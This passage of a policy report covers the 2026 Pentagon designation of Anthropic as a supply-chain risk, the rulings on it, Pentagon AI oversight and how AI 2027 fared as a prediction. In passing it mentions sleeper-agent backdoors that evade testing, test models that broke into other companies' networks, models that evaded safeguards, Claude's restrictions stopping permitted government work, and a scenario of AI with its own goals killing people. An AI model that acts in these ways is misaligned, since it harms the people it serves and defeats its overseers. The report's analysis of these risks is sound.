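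The Pentagon's technical argument had weakened by then. In a court statement of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not see the military's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The two bans were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

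Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read that law as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open dispute over its contract. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written it instead, while negotiating with the company. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but had not discussed any. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers.

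Although Anthropic won on other points, Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also rejected one of its claims against five agencies, including the health department and NASA, because the company had not shown that their steps to drop Claude were final.

Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, criticised the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of an essential tool reserves control over its lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to order civilian agencies and private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

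### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, quotes it at length. The majority's main argument has four steps:

1. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do something.
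2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls what each version will do.
3. A future version might therefore refuse a task that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary.
4. Anthropic may have good intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority did not think it mattered that Anthropic cannot access a model already in use. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon will need new versions and cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

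Katsas added that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The California case included one example, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also relied on the dispute over the overseas operation, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

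The majority dismissed Anthropic's other objections. The Pentagon had given Anthropic no advance notice, but it sent its supporting documents on 19 March and considered the company's reply, so the majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The majority accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely without examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

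Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she read the word as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

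The majority's reading fits the phrase "any person", which is broader than "an adversary" in the older law. But that reading has no obvious limit, because every developer decides in training what its model will refuse. OpenAI, for instance, says it controls the safeguards on the models it runs for the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rival models are black boxes too, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding another company was necessary, but the majority left that judgment largely to Hegseth.

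Other critics share Henderson's concern. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind in different terms.

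### Do the two rulings conflict?

Both courts could be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and the record partly supports each account.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February made the designation depend on the contract, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing. This supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Lin thought signing would not have helped, because government lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. But the lawyers said this months later, and it is weaker evidence of Hegseth's motive than what he told the company at the time.

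However, the contract dispute does not explain the wider measures, because the Pentagon could replace a supplier without banning it from civilian agencies or telling private companies to boycott it. Only Lin had to rule on those measures, and her finding of retaliation is strongest for them.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit, rather than a three-judge panel, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support a week later.

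The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. But appeals courts grant few such requests, so the outcome is uncertain. The designation remains in force in the meantime, and the losing side could still go to the Supreme Court.

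### The effect on Anthropic's business

Anthropic told the court in California that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these figures, but they are forecasts from a company that needed to show harm. The injunction also kept most of the measures from taking full effect.

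The losses on record are smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen and its federal contracts had continued, but Lin replied that this was because her injunction had protected the company.

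Contractors may now drop Claude more widely than the law requires. A company that works for the Pentagon can still use Claude if it keeps that use separate from its defence work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

The dispute seems to have done Anthropic little lasting damage outside defence. According to Anthropic's own count, civilian agencies used Claude far more in October 2026 than a year earlier, despite the month-long ban.

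### Are other companies less willing to refuse?

Several groups told the courts that the designation would frighten other suppliers. Trade associations wrote that their members feared being treated the same way without warning, and 38 people working in AI said the designation would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Anthropic makes the same argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. These statements come from Anthropic and its supporters and describe fears rather than cases where a company changed its mind.

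The other companies' contracts give mixed evidence on whether the designation pressured them to accept the Pentagon's terms. Google and xAI reportedly accepted "any lawful use" early, and Hegseth said before the designation that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so fear of the designation probably does not explain their choice. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement, but announced extra limits on surveillance three days later, which suggests that a supplier could still negotiate. In May all eight companies with classified agreements accepted "lawful operational use". The designation may have influenced some of them, but they also had a commercial reason to agree, because Anthropic's exclusion left more work for its rivals.

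The September ruling could have a stronger effect than the designation alone. A company that refuses the Pentagon's terms now knows it could lose subcontracts as well as its own contracts, and that a court challenge may fail. Anthropic could not take on new defence contracts during the more than six months it waited for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

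## Why do officials and critics see a security risk, and who oversees the contracts?

Pentagon officials and their allies in Congress mainly fear that the military could lose access to frontier models, that spies could steal or sabotage them, or that China could adopt AI faster. Critics worry more about the military's use of the models, especially to choose targets and watch Americans, and about how little independent testing the models get. The Pentagon is responsible for most of the checking, but it has cut its main testing office. Congress has ordered a common system for assessing AI models, but the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish the first assessments.

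### What officials fear

A supplier could harm the military unintentionally by changing its terms, falling behind its rivals or suffering a cyberattack, and every unit that relies on its model would be affected at once. The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the best evidence of this risk. It began after Trump's order of 27 February 2026, and about a tenth of the work was still unfinished more than six months later, so the military could not have switched suppliers quickly in an emergency. It is much weaker evidence of sabotage, because Anthropic had offered to help with the handover and apparently could not switch off a model already installed.

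The Pentagon responded by signing up more suppliers, and said its May agreements with eight companies would prevent "vendor lock". Warren suspected that it also wanted to pressure Anthropic, and cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push the company to accept "any lawful use". The Pentagon may have had both motives. Using more suppliers also increases the security risk, because it gives foreign spies more companies to attack.

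The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Someone who copied them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. An enemy could also study a stolen model for weaknesses and exploit them in the version the US military uses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, as saying that adversaries were working to "steal our most sensitive technology and exploit any weak link", though he did not point to a particular theft.

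An AI company's employees may be able to copy a model's weights without breaking in, and those who work on training could also tamper with the model. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who has criticised the Pentagon's AI contracts, warned in 2025 of "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances and could be missed by ordinary tests. Banks has singled out Chinese nationals at US AI laboratories as a concern, according to Fox. Screening by nationality would not catch an American who sold secrets, so limiting who can access the weights probably matters more.

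Another bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting AI systems. The guide would cover the security of model weights, according to FedScoop, and the vetting of staff, according to MeriTalk.

The Pentagon favours speed because it fears China. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth called the adoption of military AI "a race" and wrote that "speed wins". Courtney traces this concern to China's 2017 plan for AI development and to a US national commission's 2021 warning that the country was not ready to compete. The argument is that a military with better AI can find targets and make decisions before its opponent.

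There is less public evidence that safety rules are slowing the US down. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said the West "has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy, but Palantir profits from faster buying. Rushing also makes the other threats worse, because checking a model for tampering takes time.

### What critics fear

Critics' most serious concern is that the military will use models in lethal decisions before anyone knows how often they fail. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that testing and risk assessment usually take far longer than the Pentagon had spent on its four agreements. Judging by published results, she thought the commercial models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

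Toh and Ayoub give two examples of unreliable AI in war. Autonomous drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, and simple jamming defeated them. In Gaza, inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants contributed to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. Neither was a US operation, and Toh and Ayoub do not attribute either to a frontier model. The Minab school strike is closer to the Pentagon's own use of AI, though the language model's part in it is unknown.

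Khlaaf also sees a danger in using AI for office work, because a made-up detail in a summary can pass into a larger report and from there into a military decision. If the Pentagon trains a commercial model further on its own data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers.

Khlaaf's other example was Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025 after xAI changed its instructions. She argued that companies can steer their models towards particular views, which gives the companies too much control over military systems. The Pentagon made a similar argument against Anthropic in 2026, while expanding its work with xAI.

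The concern about surveillance stems from data the military already buys. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has purchased smartphone location data and that the Coast Guard has bought a tool for analysing social media. They argue that obtaining much of this information should require a warrant. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used a frontier model to combine such records.

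Critics also object that the companies supply much of the evidence about their own products. When DefenseScoop asked about testing in 2025, Anthropic cited its "rigorous safety testing", an international management certificate and its scores on public rankings. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. The rankings measured how often models make things up or give in to manipulation, which does not show how well a model analyses military intelligence. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get enough data about these private systems to check them properly.

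### The Pentagon's own testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for checking that major systems work in realistic conditions. The director's office is separate from the offices that buy the systems, so it has less reason to overlook their faults. The Pentagon halved the office in 2025, and its budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

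The Pentagon's testing rules are fairly strict as written. Courtney notes that government testers must use data the contractor did not use to train the model, because a model may do well on examples it has already seen. This is hard to guarantee for a commercial model, since developers train on huge collections of text and rarely publish the full contents. Each armed service also decides for itself how much evidence is enough.

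Congress tried to create a common system in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual policy law that Trump signed in December 2025. The CDAO leads the team that must develop it. The office knows the technology, but it is a poor substitute for an independent tester because it also has to meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

### Inspectors general

The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who can audit contracts and obtain department records. By law, the defense secretary can block an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. Maven and much of the classified work with frontier models involve such plans or intelligence. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies, which may make their successors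 more cautious.

### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many are meant to speed up adoption. The main ones on oversight and preparation are:

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell the defence committees when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and explain why | 30 days after each waiver |
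| 1513 | Develop security standards for companies that build or host its AI, covering insider threats and tampering | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Develop a standard way to assess AI models, then assess its major systems | Method by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1534 | Promote isolated computing environments where staff can safely try out AI | Task force by 1 April 2026 |
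| 1535 | Form a senior committee to prepare for more advanced AI, including systems with general human-level abilities | Report by 31 January 2027 |

The act also bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Intelligence agencies must track the safety, lawfulness and performance of their AI systems. An analysis in Tech Policy Press calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which named specific risks such as unlawful discrimination.

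Section 1513 comes closest to dealing with officials' fears about theft and insiders. The Pentagon must write its security standards into purchasing rules or take similar action, but it must also weigh the standards' benefits against how much they would slow AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed, given Hegseth's memorandum.

The assessments under section 1533 will arrive late for a technology that changes every few months. They are required only for "major" systems, which excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year and any used solely for research or testing. The requirement would therefore cover a widely used chatbot for filling in travel forms but not a targeting tool used by 200 intelligence officers, though the targeting tool's mistakes could be far more serious.

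The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own and must meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had set it up, though the deadline was in April. The law did not require an announcement, so the committee may already have existed. Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans.

### Senator Warren's questions

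Individual lawmakers can also ask the Pentagon directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Hegseth ten questions on 6 July 2026 and asked for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as possible. Besides requesting the full text of the eight May agreements, she asked:

- whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms that it had denied to Anthropic
- why it chose Reflection, which had not yet released a model, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives
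- whether talks with any other companies had failed
- what the agreements say about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons
- whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets, and how it checks the results
- whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including data it has bought
- how it compares different companies' models for a particular task

Answers to these questions would fill several of the largest gaps in the public record. The question about target checking matters most, because Congress could examine the checking procedure without seeing any company's secrets.

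It is unclear whether Hegseth replied. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given no details about the contracts after earlier congressional requests, including her own letter in March. A senator's letter has no legal force, and as a minority-party member Warren could not issue a subpoena on her own.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed legally requiring large AI suppliers to make such disclosures. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions.

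According to Vincent, a covered company would have to:

1. Describe its security measures and who has access to its model weights and training.
2. Disclose suspected security incidents, unauthorized access, theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being told to.
3. Certify at least every 90 days that the information it has submitted is still accurate and complete.
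4. Report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them.
5. Report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is "material".

The bill also provides for voluntary security guidance. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks stressed insider threats and foreign theft. Critics and officials could both support the reporting rules because security failures and dangerous model behaviour would be reported to the same place. The rules would probably cover incidents like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

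The number of companies the bill would cover depends on how officials value a deal. OpenAI's main agreement would pass the threshold if they counted its maximum value, but fall far below it if they counted only the money committed by March 2026. A developer could also avoid the rules if its model reached the military mainly through another contractor's software, as Claude did through Palantir's.

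The seven-day deadline also has a weakness, because it starts when someone finds that a problem is material, and the company will usually make that judgment. A company that took a month to decide might still report on time. The 90-day certification would help somewhat, since executives would have to vouch regularly for the whole record.

Even with these faults, the bill would give the Pentagon better information about its suppliers' security. It would do much less to check the Pentagon's own conduct, because companies would be reporting to the department. Their reports would not show whether an officer relied too heavily on a model or an analyst used one to track Americans.

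### The fiscal 2027 act

Congress had not finished the next defence authorization act by early December 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' drafts as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The chambers took different approaches to this on AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would write the rules on autonomous weapons into law and create a central record of system failures and near misses. The testing office would have to check that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, which would be hard with a third of its budget. The committee also called for security standards for AI agents and a study of whether reliance on AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills.

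The House draft gave the Pentagon more discretion. The department would have a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, Basumallik and colleagues note, although in June Trump had already ordered an update within 90 days. The House Armed Services Committee paired a programme for reporting AI incidents with a framework for deploying models rapidly. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report problems through a protected channel, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. This could reveal errors that a commander or supplier would prefer to keep quiet.

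Both chambers published new versions of the defence authorisation bill on 8 December that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme on automated tools for protecting data in AI systems, as well as sections on regional test hubs and the testing office's leadership. None of these proposals binds the Pentagon until Congress passes a final text and the president signs it.

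### Which risks does no check cover?

The largest gap in oversight is software that recommends targets to people. The Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and the duty to tell Congress about waivers apply only to weapons. Maven sends its recommendations to an officer, so it can influence thousands of strikes without counting as an autonomous weapon. No law requires the Pentagon to measure how often those recommendations are wrong or how often officers reject them.

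The fiscal 2026 provisions in the table also do not require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it uses a model to search purchased data about Americans. Pentagon lawyers can approve a search in private, and the people in the data are unlikely to find out.

Existing rules only partly cover security at AI companies. Standard defence contracts already require suppliers to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule mainly covers systems that hold military information, and developers usually keep their model weights on their own commercial systems. Unless section 1513 or the Banks–Gillibrand bill closes this gap, the Pentagon may depend on a company's goodwill to learn that someone has stolen a model the military uses.

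Dependence on integrators such as Palantir gets even less attention. Hegseth's rule on replaceable parts could eventually help if officials apply it to Palantir's software as well as to the models inside it.

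## How well did the AI 2027 scenario predict military contracting?

AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI published in April 2025, correctly predicted that the Pentagon would contract directly with a leading AI company, but this happened more than a year earlier than predicted. The scenario also described one dominant company working ever more closely with the government, but the Pentagon bought from several companies and fell out with one of them. The scenario's boldest claims about the government concern 2027, so it is too early to judge most of them.

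### A scenario is not a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. *AI 2027* follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and builds AI that far outperforms the best humans at every mental task. In one ending, OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

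A forecast usually gives a probability for one event by a deadline, such as a 70% chance that the Pentagon signs a contract with a leading AI company by the end of 2026. A scenario joins many events into one story, and every added detail makes the story less likely. If six independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 26%. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that anyone who writes a full story will get a lot of things wrong, but that doing so can show whether a possible future is coherent.

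A scenario that always follows the most likely outcome also leaves out surprises. Lifland gave the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. Such an event has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team probably should have included more such events.

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to check their work, writing on the AI 2027 website, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Lifland said they tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions, including government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. It is therefore fair to judge the scenario's broad claims about government more strictly than its details.

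Any assessment of the scenario should also allow some leeway on its dates, because the AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach general human-level ability but thought it would more likely than not take longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile of speed.

### The claims about the state

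In the scenario, the government becomes more involved as the models become more dangerous. OpenBrain shows its latest model to officials in February 2027, who are most interested in how well it can hack. The president considers nationalising the company, but advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. After China steals the model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. Alexander described the outcome as a "defense-contractor-like relationship", which is milder than the government-run project that Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in 2024.

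| Claim | Predicted date | What happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | OpenAI won an award in June 2025, and three rivals followed in July | Right, but more than a year late |
| The work covers cyber, data analysis and research | Late 2026 | The agreements covered these areas, but also office work | Mostly right |
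| The contract is an other transaction agreement with a "DX" rating, the top priority for defence orders | Late 2026 | The Pentagon used this type of agreement, but no DX rating is publicly known | Half right |
| The Pentagon announces the contract, but the company does not emphasise it | Late 2026 | The companies promoted their awards, though most terms stayed secret until September 2026 | Mostly wrong |
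| Bureaucracy slows integration | Late 2026 | ChatGPT took almost seven months to reach GenAI.mil, but the military was already using Claude in a war | Partly right |
| The government adds security requirements to the contract | February 2027 | Congress ordered security standards for the Pentagon's AI suppliers | Not yet due |
| Everyone working on the models needs a security clearance, and some safety sympathisers lose their jobs or influence | May 2027 | Some OpenAI engineers have clearances, but there is no public sign of a government-ordered purge | Not yet due |
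| The military has not yet put the latest models into its command systems | August 2027 | Staff used Claude inside the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran | Too cautious |
| The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to give weaker companies' data centres to the leader | August 2027 | Hegseth threatened to use the Act in February 2026, for a different purpose | Not yet due |
| A joint committee of officials and executives oversees the leading company | October 2027 | No such committee is publicly known | Not yet due |
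| The president uses the Act to shut down rivals' most advanced AI projects (slowdown ending only) | November 2027 | Nothing similar has happened | Not yet due |

Some reviewers have used a different version of the scenario's main claim about contracts. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) quotes the scenario as saying that the Pentagon "begins scaling up" direct contracts, and dates this to early 2026. In the original text, the Pentagon only "begins contracting" with OpenBrain, and not until late 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's estimates of AI progress, may have used a summary or a draft.

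A prediction that contracting would scale up in early 2026 would be nearly right, because OpenAI agreed that February to run its models on classified networks, but a prediction that it would begin in late 2026 is clearly wrong on timing.

### Why the contracts came early

OpenAI won its award less than eleven weeks after AI 2027 came out. Some of what the scenario described had already happened before its release, when Claude was on Palantir's classified system and OpenAI had some Air Force work. An observer who simply extended the trend in April 2025 would probably have chosen an earlier date than AI 2027 did.

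AI 2027 was probably wrong about the cause. In the scenario, the government takes AI seriously once a model can compete with the best human hackers. The Pentagon started buying much sooner, when the models were useful mainly for reading, writing and searching, partly because it feared falling behind China.

AI 2027 makes the same mistake about military operations. In its August 2027 entry, the president is still asking whether it is safe to connect AI to command networks, and a footnote explains that the military has only tried out older models for data analysis and surveillance. The real military was using Claude to help identify targets about 18 months before that date. It is unclear how recent that version of Claude was, but the use went well beyond a trial.

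The scenario's claim about bureaucracy was more accurate, as security approvals delayed ChatGPT and Grok by months. But *AI 2027* did not anticipate how hard the Pentagon would push against its own rules. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes AI as the first major test of Hegseth's plan to buy technology at "wartime speed". GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* adds that Hegseth gave every armed service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects modelled on his seven priority projects.

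The scenario also leaves out integrators such as Palantir. Claude reached classified users inside Palantir's software, which already had approval, so slow procurement held back direct contracts more than it held back the use of models.

### One company or several

In the scenario, OpenBrain's US rivals are three to nine months behind it. AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), puts the real gap between the top US companies at zero to two months.

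Because several companies had models of similar quality, the Pentagon could sign with four of them in about a month, add more in 2026, and replace Claude when Anthropic refused its terms. A government that depended on OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, would have had far less freedom to choose or replace suppliers.

The Pentagon now treats reliance on one supplier as a mistake, which makes some of the scenario's later steps less likely. One of them, taking computing power from weaker companies, makes sense if the government has chosen to back a single company with a clear lead. The Pentagon could still change course if one company pulled well ahead.

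### Was the contracting quiet?

AI 2027 predicted that the Pentagon would begin contracting "quietly", though a footnote adds that it would announce the contract publicly. The real awards were not quiet, since OpenAI and xAI both used theirs to launch government businesses and the $200 million figure was widely reported.

OpenAI's training agreement with Cyber Command fits the description much better, because almost nobody noticed it. The only earlier human-written discussion Poulson found was a LinkedIn post from a company that analyses government purchasing. But training staff is a modest version of the cyber work the scenario describes.

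The contents of the main agreements were also secret for more than a year, until The Intercept obtained them through a lawsuit. AI 2027 correctly predicted that the public would know little about the relationship, but it was wrong about which part would be hidden.

### Does the Anthropic dispute resemble the purge?

In May 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's Pentagon contract requires security clearances for anyone working on its models. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and "AI safety sympathizers" lose their roles or jobs, the last group because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. FutureSearch compares this to the government's blacklisting of Anthropic, a company known for its focus on safety, and argues that in both cases the government treated a commitment to safety as disloyalty.

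Some evidence supports this. Officials described Anthropic as disloyal, and the California court found that the government had punished it for its speech, though the appeals court in Washington disagreed about the government's motive.

The comparison fails in other ways. In the scenario, officials remove individuals so that a secret project can continue without leaks, whereas the real government cut ties with a whole company over a public dispute and did not decide who could work there. The safety concerns also differed, as some OpenBrain researchers fear that the AI has its own goals, while Anthropic wanted to stop people from using Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

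The purge in AI 2027 brings OpenBrain further under government control and leaves fewer people inside to object, whereas the blacklisting pushed Anthropic away from the Pentagon. The Pentagon lost access to the model it used for most of its classified work. Anthropic also fought the measures in court, with some success, but courts play almost no part in the scenario. AI 2027 dismisses them and Congress in a footnote as too slow, divided or deferential to the president to stop OpenBrain.

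FutureSearch also overstates the match on the Defense Production Act when it writes that the Pentagon threatened "exactly that" against Anthropic. In AI 2027, the White House plans to use the Act to move computing power from weaker companies to the leading one, and in the slowdown ending the companies' leaders agree to it. Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make an unwilling company supply its model without restrictions. AI 2027 named the right law but placed the event about 18 months too late and gave a different reason for using it.

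OpenAI is a closer match for OpenBrain, as FutureSearch points out. In the story, OpenBrain keeps on good terms with the White House because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them". OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic refused and expanded its military work. AI 2027 raises concerns about what the state would do with a willing company, but it has no equivalent of Anthropic, a supplier that tried to limit how the military used its product. This is probably the scenario's largest omission on military contracting.

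### The authors' own grading and later reviews

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed and that most of the descriptive claims were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a common programming test was 74.5% by mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%.

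The 65% figure is an average of the category scores, which the authors used because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. One category, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, scored 17%. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts explains that this was mostly because the authors had changed their minds about how large the speed-up was to begin with.

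The grading covered only the scenario's text about 2025. AI 2027 places the Pentagon contract in late 2026, so the score was not affected by the contract happening far earlier than predicted.

The grading is still useful because it shows that politics and technology moved at different speeds. The first contracts and the threat to use the Defense Production Act came early, while the technology was running late. At 65% of the scenario's pace, steps from May 2027 would happen around the middle of 2028, but that figure is a poor guide to when the remaining political steps might happen.

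Later assessments have been somewhat more favourable about the scenario's technology forecasts. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortened the scenario team's forecasts of when AI would automate coding. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in December 2026 MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely correct on AI companies' revenue, data centre spending, power use, coding and hacking, but badly wrong on society, the economy and regulation. Johannes Haus, a consultant who has split the scenario into 66 testable claims, had until recently put real progress at about 70% of what it projected. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario "feels roughly on track".

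Some critics don't accept that AI 2027 deserves grading. The linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus described it as fiction rather than science. Those objections apply to its method more than to any particular claim, and its individual claims can still turn out true or false.

### What Kokotajlo expected of governments in 2021

Kokotajlo had tried the same method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. The essay came out more than a year before ChatGPT and anticipated chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, models that reason in steps, and AI agents. It is the main reason many people took AI 2027 seriously.

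Its record on governments is weaker. Kokotajlo foresaw a fight between the US and China over computer chips, but he put it in 2024, and the US imposed its main restrictions in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to increase greatly, until political groups were using separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he "basically missed this". He usually explained that governments, companies and political parties had been slower to use the technology harmfully than he had feared, but he had begun to doubt this explanation because such influence would be hard for outsiders to detect.

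Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast probably had powerful institutions adopting AI earlier than they did, and AI 2027, which he co-wrote in 2025, predicted that the military would adopt it later than it did. His success at predicting the technology does not seem to carry over to politics, where a few officials can change the outcome with a single decision.

### How hindsight and vague wording help a scenario

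A reader who already knows what happened can find a match for almost any general claim. For example, if blacklisting a company counts as fulfilling the scenario's May 2027 purge, then a failed security clearance, a resignation or a cancelled grant might count too, and a claim that so many events could confirm is very hard to prove wrong.

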